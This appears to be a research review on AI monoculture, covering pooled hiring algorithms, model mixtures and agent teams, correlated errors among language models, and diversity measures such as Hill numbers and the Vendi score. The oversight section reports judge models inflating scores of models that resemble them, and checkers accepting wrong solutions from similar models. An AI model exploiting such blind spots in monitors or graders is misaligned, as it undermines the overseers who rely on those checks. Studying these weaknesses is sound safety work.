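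Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating firms that hired from 1,000 candidates. On average, hires were best under the pooled system, slightly worse under separate algorithms, and worse still under an ordinary shared algorithm. In another simulation, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and learned from how well each hire performed. Firms lost far less value through poor choices under the pooled system than under either alternative, and by the end it had produced about as much information on which candidates were best as the separate algorithms had.

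This reply relies on much of the case for diversity, because the pooled system works well only if its components differ. If they all undervalue the same people, averaging will preserve the mistake. The argument supports combining varied algorithms in one system, but it doesn't justify a company running copies of one model.

Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that pooling is practical. One employer might use a personality test and another might look at social media, and a pooled system would need both for every candidate. If the variety comes from the judgement of hiring managers, the system would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating. Pooling language models is easier, since a company can send one question to several providers. The answers can still be hard to combine, because a program that averages numerical scores can't do the same with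 two different legal opinions.

It is also unclear who would run such a system. Hedden and Raghavan write that "there is no social planner who can just 'choose the right algorithm'". A commercial vendor would have to get rival employers to share what they know about candidates. Its customers would want the best person now, rather than a less certain candidate whose performance would provide data that helps others. A public body might care more about later users, but it would still need the employers' data.

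Hedden and Raghavan rely partly on competition to fill this gap. If a shared algorithm overlooks good candidates, a firm can profit by finding them some other way. They cite a result showing that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of hires is always at least half of the maximum possible, and usually much closer to the maximum. That protection weakens if newcomers can't get the data they need to compete.

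### Mixing models or sampling the best one

Mixture-of-Agents is a simple way to pool answers from language models. Several models answer a question, and another model reads their answers and writes a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that using several different models to write the initial answers consistently gave better results.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the benefit came from using different models or from having several answers. They kept the same aggregator but replaced the six models' answers with six answers from the strongest model. They tested both versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares responses with reference answers to the same real instructions. The strongest model on its own won 53.1% of comparisons. Aggregating answers from the six different models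 raised this to 59.1%, and aggregating six answers from the strongest model raised it to 65.7%.

They also tried 13 mixtures of three small models, one specialised in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The general-knowledge model acted as aggregator in the last two rows.

| | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
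| Specialist answering once | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best mixture for that subject | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six answers from the specialist | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

In code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. In mathematics, even combining six of the specialist's answers did worse than using one, probably because the aggregator was weak at the subject and made some good answers worse.

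The last row applies only if the operator knows which specialist to use. When Li and colleagues combined the three subjects and used the model with the best overall average for all of them, two mixtures beat it by only 0.17 and 0.35 points.

Across about 70 combinations of models and settings in these experiments, results improved with both the proposers' average accuracy and the variety of their answers, but accuracy had the larger effect in all three subjects. Adding a different model helps if it is good enough. After pooling 30 answers from one model, Li and colleagues gained about 2 points by adding a different model of similar quality, and lost more than 1.5 points by adding one that was 5% worse.

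### Later results on mixing

Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and later work supports the condition about quality more than the general preference for one model. Chen found that a mixed group of about equally good models beat repeated answers from the best of them. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), copies of the best model scored 78.6% in one test, and an equal mixture of all eight models scored 75.7%. A method that chose models to propose answers based on how well they worked together scored 81.2% with only two of the eight. In another test, the copies scored 38.0%, the equal mixture 44.1%, and the chosen team 49.8%.

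The best model to combine with a leading one may be a smaller model rather than another leading one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained little over the better model alone, because the two gave similar answers. A mix that included a specially trained version of a smaller open model gained more than four times as much.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, report that two different agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. They used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of their main comparisons is between a mixture of three models and the average of the three, not the best. Beating the average is much easier than beating the best, so this doesn't contradict Li and colleagues.

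*When Agents Disagree* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to how well the system picks or combines answers. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one model is right on 80, another is right on 70, and at least one of them is right on 92. Both are then right on 58, and exactly one is right on 34. To beat the stronger model, the system must pick the right answer on more than 22 of those 34, or about 65%. Choosing at random would average 75 right answers overall, fewer than the stronger model gets alone. A buyer who can't check answers reliably therefore has good reason to prefer one strong model.

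### One agent or a team

A related choice is whether to use one agent or several, even if they all run on the same model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without checking them. The other three used debate, a coordinator, or both.

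The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team. In financial analysis, for example, the best team raised the rate from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
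| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but it varied greatly between tasks. Financial analysis divides naturally, because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings and a third can study its operations. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps. The teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although any agent could easily see both, and used up their budget on messages.

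Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This threshold is a useful warning but a weak rule, because the office tasks are an exception and the estimate depends on a statistical term that the researchers treat only as a "directional pattern" after allowing for the small number of benchmarks. Their full statistical model explained 37.3% of the variation in new cases, only slightly more than the 36.0% explained by one that used just the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

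Most of these teams used a single model, so the experiments tested teamwork more than diversity. In 13 further tests on web research, Kim and colleagues mixed models within teams. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Better models may coordinate better, but they also leave less room for a team to improve on a single agent.

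More recent work suggests that many reported gains from teams of agents came from extra computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that need several linked facts. When both used the same amount of reasoning text, single agents matched or beat teams. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent struggles to use the information it is given well.

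Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could also make several attempts. In one of the audited studies, one agent answered 67.0% of questions correctly, a debate among five agents reached 71.5%, and a simple vote among five answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%.

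*PACE* also proves that if all agents start with the same information, their messages can't add any. Messages may still help the agents think, but so would giving one agent more time. The proof fits the results for financial analysis, where the agents could gather different evidence. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) similarly describes the benefits of teams as conditional, and lists problems that a single agent avoids, such as conflicting versions of the work and waiting for the slowest member.

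### Rare joint failures

Defenders of diversity can accept all these scores and still object that an average doesn't show the failures they fear most, those that affect everyone at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) repeats the warning that shared scoring rules can introduce correlated failures.

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to decide which patients to see first, and on any given day each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for the whole day. If the hospitals share one model, all ten will lose it on the same day about once every three years. If they use ten models that fail independently, one hospital will lose its model about every 100 days, but two or more will do so on the same day only about once in 60 years. On average, the hospitals spend the same total number of days without a model in both cases. The shared model is much more dangerous if hospitals send patients to one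 another in an emergency, but no worse if each hospital has to cope alone.

None of the comparisons of mixtures and teams above measured this risk, and Hedden and Raghavan's simulations include no event that disables the shared algorithm. Taking six answers from one model would not protect against a fault in that model either. The hospitals could keep one main model and a tested fallback, which would preserve most of the benefit of using the best model. The example also assumes that the ten models fail independently, but models from different companies may not.

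### Power over the single system

The other main reply concerns the power of whoever controls the system. An operator that ranks every applicant in an industry can change thousands of people's prospects with one update, by mistake or on purpose. Pooling algorithms doesn't solve this, because the operator still decides which ones to include and how much weight to give each. Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have proposed a legal ban on any single firm or its software controlling hiring or lending across a whole sector.

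Hedden and Raghavan say little about this kind of power. Their argument from competition implies that an inaccurate monopolist would lose customers, but its customers are employers, and a system could satisfy them while treating some applicants unfairly. Those applicants would have nowhere else to go. A single system is easier to audit, but this helps only if a regulator or court can inspect it and order changes. If the operator refuses, the regulator's last resort is to shut the system down, which is hard to do when employers have no working alternative.

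## Do AI models fail together more than task difficulty explains?

A second system is a useful alternative only if it succeeds on some of the cases where the first one fails. Researchers agree that language models often fail on the same cases. They disagree about whether this happens more often than expected, and the answer depends on the baseline they use.

Any claim that models fail together too often needs a baseline, because the match expected by chance depends on how accurate the models are. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. An observed match of 85% would be barely above chance. For two models that are each right half the time, chance gives only 50%, so a match of 85% would be far above it. The mildest baseline in use assumes that models choose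 among wrong answers at random. A stricter one also accounts for the models' accuracy, and the strictest accounts for some questions being harder than others.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

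Difficulty alone doesn't raise this measure, because it counts only questions that both models get wrong. But the measure can rise when one wrong option is more tempting than the others. If one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of all mistakes and the other two split the rest equally, two unconnected models will pick the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both miss. Tempting options alone could produce a figure like the one on HELM.

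*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong answer would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100% across these questions. When every model picks the same "wrong" option, the answer key may be wrong.

Kim and colleagues also looked for features of models that predict agreement. On HELM, their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of their joint errors. That rises to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but by only 2 points if they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added nearly 7 points and high accuracy about 5. The link with accuracy may arise partly because accurate models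 are mostly wrong on the trickiest questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this, or for wrong answers that are close to the right one.

Shared errors distort evaluation when one model grades another. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model is right on 62 of those 80 questions and on 3 of the other 20, so its true score is 65. If it also gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of those 20, the judge marks those answers correct and scores it 74. The judge also marks down a better model whenever that model is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found both distortions in real leaderboard data, and some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

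They also simulated hiring, with 20 language models scoring real CVs against real job descriptions. When 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If every firm had picked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got none. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because competent firms should all reject someone who can't do the job.

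When each firm had one vacancy, the firms hired the fewest highly rated applicants if they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each company, although these models were more alike than randomly selected ones. When all firms shared one model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts, but applying widely helped less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

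### Allowing for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the product of the probabilities that the two models give each answer option, summed over the options and averaged over all the questions. Because this measure uses probabilities, two models that split 51 to 49 in opposite directions still count as similar. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

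For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and are always fully confident. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

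Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI oversight, in which one model grades or trains another. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for those models' accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company therefore isn't enough to avoid this bias.

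In another experiment, they trained stronger models on answers written by weaker ones. The stronger model tended to improve more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before this training, presumably because the weaker model then had more to teach it.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a related effect when one model checks another's solutions. The checker accepted wrong solutions more often when the two models' solutions were more alike. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from having a model from another family check it.

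Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate bands, and people are most likely to trust the most accurate models as overseers.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) makes that trend less certain. It tested 12 models on common-sense questions, and the five pairs with the most similar failures were all weaker open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. For each pair, the paper took the questions that at least one model missed and measured the share that both missed. This share tends to be higher for weak models even when their failures are unrelated. In that case, it is 33% if each model is wrong half the time and 5% if each is wrong a tenth of the time. The result may therefore be compatible with the earlier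 trend.

CAPA doesn't adjust for question difficulty. Suppose two models are always right on easy questions and right half the time on hard ones, and their mistakes on the hard ones are unrelated. If half the questions are hard and each has four options, the models agree on 66.7% of questions. Both are 75% accurate, so CAPA's expected agreement is 58.3%. CAPA is then 0.2, solely because the same questions are hard for both models.

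Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models are more alike. That conclusion about the trend is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the similarity at any one level of accuracy comes from difficulty.

### Forecasts and estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts their correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3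 found among human forecasters in earlier research.

The figure of 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it seems, because every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and several forecasters each pick a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random without reading the question. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each forecaster's numbers have a variance of 1/12. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is therefore 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

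Other results in the study are better evidence of shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Metaculus users' combined forecast was also much more accurate than the best model's (average squared error of 0.084 versus 0.161), which means many of the questions were predictable in principle. But the users could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background.

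More recent models also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't capture. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Grok 4 was the third most accurate of five forecasters. Yet excluding it from the best team lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. If question difficulty were all that similar models had in common, they should have been more interchangeable. The test had only 113 questions, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

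Numerical estimates provide a sharper test because each error is either too high or too low. A hard question should make estimates scatter, but difficulty doesn't obviously explain why different models should all guess too high. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 estimation problems. Each model answered each problem about 350 times, so they could separate the model's consistent error on a problem from the random variation between attempts.

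The random variation was unrelated across agents, as the usual argument for averaging requires. But it was small compared with the consistent errors, and a team of 30 copies typically had only 1.7% less error than a single agent.

Different models also had similar consistent errors, partly because they tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between two models' errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69, so the models still tended to err in the same direction on the same problems. Removing the trend also largely fixes the problem with Spiro's measure, because the correct answer no longer drives the correlation.

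This is the best evidence so far that something beyond ordinary difficulty makes models fail together, although the models tested had at most 72 billion parameters. It doesn't identify the cause. The models may have learned the same mistaken facts, or some problems may mislead anyone who reasons about them in the obvious way. Errors in the answer key are probably a minor factor, because removing the 5.5% of problems that an audit flagged made little difference.

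### Adding difficulty to the baseline

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much of the apparent monoculture on the two leaderboards remains after allowing for task difficulty. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

They used item response theory, a statistical method for analysing exams. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that model j gets question i right is:

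P(right) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is the question's difficulty (higher values mean easier questions), and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and large positive numbers approach 100%.

A model with an ability of 0.5 has a 93% chance of getting an easy question right (a = 1, d = 1) and a 31% chance of getting a hard one right (a = 1, d = −1). The method assumes that once ability and difficulty are fixed, one model's result doesn't affect another's.

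To look for further dependence, Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and calculate how strongly these residuals correlate between models. If two models with this ability both miss the hard question, each has a residual of −0.31, and the product is about 0.1. If both miss the easy question, the residuals are −0.93 and the product is about 0.87. Joint failures on easy questions therefore contribute much more to the correlation.

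In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied four baselines to 72 models on HELM and 451 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Two were based on the measures of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, and the third was item response theory with every question equally difficult. All three showed substantial positive correlations between models. The fourth let difficulty vary, and the correlations shrank sharply. For some pairs of models, a strong positive correlation became slightly negative.

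Zinner (2026) found a similar result in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, published by the research site Future Shock. Across 395 models, the median CAPA was 0.498, but the median residual correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. A separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small positive correlation of 0.068.

Jo and colleagues use "difficulty" in a broad sense in their experiment. They treat each answer option as a separate item, so a question with four options becomes four items. A model gets a wrong option "right" by not choosing it, and a wrong option that many models choose counts as difficult. The baseline therefore accounts for wrong options that would tempt anyone. But if all the models had learned the same false claim from the same web pages, the baseline would count that as difficulty too.

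### How similar models hide their similarity

The method has a more basic weakness, because it estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose ten copies of one model always give identical answers, so that on every question either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The best-fitting baseline then predicts certain success on the first kind of question and certain failure on the second. These predictions are perfect and leave no correlation unexplained, so the method can't distinguish ten identical models from ten independent ones.

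In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. They began with only OpenAI's models, which are likely to share designs and training data, and the correlations among these models' results on HELM looked like noise. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The added models had answered some of the "hard" questions correctly, which showed that those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

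Jo and colleagues repeated the test with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these programs were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed unrelated when compared only with each other. Their similarity became visible when the researchers added other types of program, including 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random.

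The same problem affects averages over a large group. When a baseline fits each question's difficulty closely to the models' results, the positive and negative residuals on that question roughly cancel, so the average correlation across all pairs tends to be near zero whatever the models have in common. The method can identify pairs that are unusually alike, but it can hardly detect mistakes that every model makes. Zinner's median of −0.018 is therefore weak evidence against a blind spot shared by the whole group.

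Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any dependence between models. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers. If we sort the questions into eight types, one for each pattern, each model's chance of success on a given type is either 0% or 100%. On the type "first two wrong, third right", for example, the first two models have a 0% chance and the third has a 100% chance. No randomness is left within each type, so the models are independent there, and mixing the types in the right proportions reproduces the original data exactly.

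A baseline with eight types of question for three models doesn't explain anything. The theorem shows that data on right and wrong answers can't determine how flexible the baseline should be, so researchers have to decide what counts as an ordinary reason for models to agree. Jo and colleagues advise them to justify that choice in advance, include varied models and questions, and check whether their conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

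Even if the answer is "subjective", some answers are better than others. When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters. The clusters matched the models' developers and families but not their overall accuracy, and strengths in particular subjects didn't seem to explain them. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard contains some real monoculture. On HELM, almost all the differences between models were in overall ability, and the researchers can't tell whether those models are independent or too similar for the method to work.

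Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found some support for both the fear of monoculture and the opposite complaint, that equally accurate models give the same person different results for no good reason. The models were clearly similar, but people were rarely shut out with no recourse, and changing the prompt produced some variety even within one model. This is more reassuring than the 20% exclusion in Kim and colleagues' simulation, but that figure depends heavily on each firm interviewing only a quarter of its applicants.

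### What the dispute changes

A benefits office that needs a backup can ignore much of this argument. Suppose its main model makes mistakes on 100 of every 1,000 claims, and a backup from another company also gets 60 of those 100 wrong. Shared difficulty alone could explain those 60, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but the backup can correct at most 40 mistakes whatever the cause.

How the office should handle the remaining 60 depends on the cause. If the documents are illegible or the rules contradict each other, a third model will probably fail too, so the office would do better to ask for clearer documents or pass those claims to a caseworker. But if both models learned an outdated rule from the same websites, a model trained on the current regulations could get most of the 60 right.

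A buyer may not need to know which explanation is true, because it can only choose among existing models, and Chen's co-failure rate measures how often all of those fail together. The explanation matters more to a government or developer that could pay for a differently trained model, since questions that are "hard for every model" today may be hard only because companies train their models in similar ways.

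### An experiment that could separate the causes

Comparing existing models can't settle the matter, since models from different companies differ in many ways at once and still share much of their training data. A better test would change one thing about the models while keeping the questions fixed.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the same open models before and after preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or other models preferred. The agents chose between a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. After preference optimisation, the correlation between agents' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. The questions were the same, so something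 about the training must have caused the increase.

However, the agents in each comparison were copies of one model. The result shows that this training made a model repeat its own mistakes more consistently, which could happen without making two companies' models more alike. In a separate test of four model families, Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Both kinds of pair answered the same questions, so the gap is good evidence that the models themselves contribute to the correlation. The 0.40 correlation between different models could come from difficulty, shared training or both.

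Researchers could divide up that remainder by training models of the same design, size and accuracy from scratch, with some pairs learning from the same text and others from separate collections. All the models would then answer the same new questions. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of the questions. If two models failed independently, both would be wrong on 4%. The table shows two results that would lead to opposite conclusions.

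| | Both wrong, same training text | Both wrong, separate training text |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty is the main cause | 12% | 11% |
| Shared training text is the main cause | 12% | 5% |

In both rows, pairs with the same text fail together 8 points more often than independence predicts. With separate text, that excess falls to 7 points in the first row and 1 point in the second. Bommasani and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment when they compared simple models trained on the same or separate records. Researchers could likewise test the effect of training methods by varying the method and keeping the text fixed.

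Separate collections of text can repeat the same popular myths, so the first row wouldn't prove that the questions were hard in themselves. Showing that would require a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models. Human ratings are one candidate, but *RIDE* (2025) found only a moderate rank correlation, about −0.52, between people's difficulty ratings and the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions.

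Building the difficulty into the questions may work better. Researchers could write pairs of problems that need the same number of steps, where a well-known misconception applies to only one problem in each pair. If models failed together much more often on the problems with the misconception, the number of steps couldn't be the reason. Training even a few models at the scale of today's leading systems would be extremely expensive, so the first versions of this experiment would probably have to use small models.

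## Which measures of diversity predict shared failure?

An organisation choosing models this month can't wait for controlled training experiments. If it has its own tasks with known answers, it can count how often the models fail together. Otherwise, it needs a measure of diversity as a proxy, which is useful only if groups of models that score higher on it share fewer mistakes.

### Provider counts and market shares

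The crudest measure is the number of providers, which requires only a list of suppliers. It treats a provider with 1% of the market the same as one with 98%. Ecologists had a similar problem with rare and common species, and dealt with it using Hill numbers, which convert shares into an effective number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares, the Hill number of order q is:

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

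At order 1 the exponent divides by zero, so ecologists use the formula's limit as the order approaches 1, which is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Suppose three providers hold 70%, 20% and 10% of a market.

| Order | Calculation | Effective number of providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | every provider counts once | 3 |
| 1 | exp(0.802) | 2.23 |
| 2 | 1 ÷ (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) | 1.85 |
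| Infinity | 1 ÷ 0.7 | 1.43 |

Higher orders give more weight to the largest provider. Two customers picked at random have a 54% chance of using the same provider, and the order-2 value is the inverse of that chance, 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers require known shares and ignore similarity between species. If the provider with 20% of the market resells the leader's model, the shares of the underlying models are 90% and 10%, and the effective number at order 1 falls from 2.23 to 1.38. Even an accurate count of separate companies is little help in predicting shared mistakes, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were only slightly more likely to give identical wrong answers than models from different companies. Market shares are much better for estimating how many customers would lose service if one provider had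 an outage.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended the effective number to items that are partly alike. The user first chooses a similarity function, which typically gives each pair of items a value between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). For n models, these values form a table K with n rows and n columns. The score uses the eigenvalues of K ÷ n, which are numbers describing how the variety in the group divides among independent directions. They add up to 1, and they are never negative if the similarity function meets a technical condition called positive semidefiniteness. They can therefore take the place of market shares:

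Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two identical models and one wholly different model, the table is:

| | Model A | Copy of A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dividing by 3 gives eigenvalues of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score is exp(0.637), or 1.89. Removing the copy would raise the score to 2, even though the copy could take over if model A's server crashed. A designer who wants redundancy therefore has to count backups separately.

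Groups with very different weaknesses can have the same score. If every pair of models in a group of three has a similarity of 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the score is again 1.89. In the group with the copy, any flaw in model A affects two of the three members, enough to decide a majority vote. In the other group, whether a flaw in one model also appears in another depends on what the models have in common.

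The Vendi score does have an advantage over the average dissimilarity between pairs, which hardly rises when a large, varied group becomes more varied. With two, four and eight equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of item, average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, while the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8. Calculating the score is trivial for a dozen models, but *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that the amount of computation generally grows with the cube of the number of items, which matters when comparing many thousands of separate answers.

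A model that produces gibberish will raise the Vendi Score, because it resembles nothing else in the group. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, and *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds the quality of each item into the score.

The choice of similarity function matters most. Suppose a company runs ten agents, seven from one provider, two from another and one from a third. If similarity means having the same provider, the Vendi score is 2.23, the same as the Hill number of order 1. The same agents might score little more than 1 if similarity means giving answers with the same meaning.

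### Semantic distance and the "Artificial Hivemind"

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists u and v is:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The similarity between two answers is 1 if the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction, and about 0 if the lists are unrelated. The semantic distance between two models is 1 minus the average similarity of their answers to the same prompts. Measuring it requires a sample of answers but no answer key.

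In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity by collecting 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from people's conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random. Some of the overlap was word for word, as when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a range of phone cases.

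Random pairs are a weak baseline, because any two sensible answers to one request will share a topic and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

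Counting ideas does not require an embedding. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The effective number of comparisons, at order 1, was 6.23, but some models had offered several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one, it was 1.86. The models clearly repeat one another on this request, but people might too. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers for comparison.

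An unoriginal metaphor isn't a mistake. Two models could use the same river metaphor and still make different errors in a tax calculation, so we need a separate test of whether semantic distance predicts shared errors, using questions with right and wrong answers.

### Differences in what agents do

For agents that act rather than write, Bettini and colleagues measured diversity with System Neural Diversity (SND). Given an observation o, each agent i has a policy πᵢ that assigns probabilities to its possible actions. SND is the average distance between these probabilities across all pairs of agents and a set of observations O:

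SND = average over pairs i, j and observations o of W(πᵢ(o), πⱼ(o))

W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For one-dimensional actions that follow bell curves, it is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²), where μ is the average action and σ is the spread. If one robot pushes with an average force of −0.3, another with 0.1, and both have the same spread, they are 0.4 apart.

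The calculation requires access to every agent's policy, including what it would do in situations that only its teammates faced. This is easy in a simulation but harder with commercial language models, which don't usually provide the probabilities of everything they might do. There is also no obvious way to measure how different sending an email is from deleting a file.

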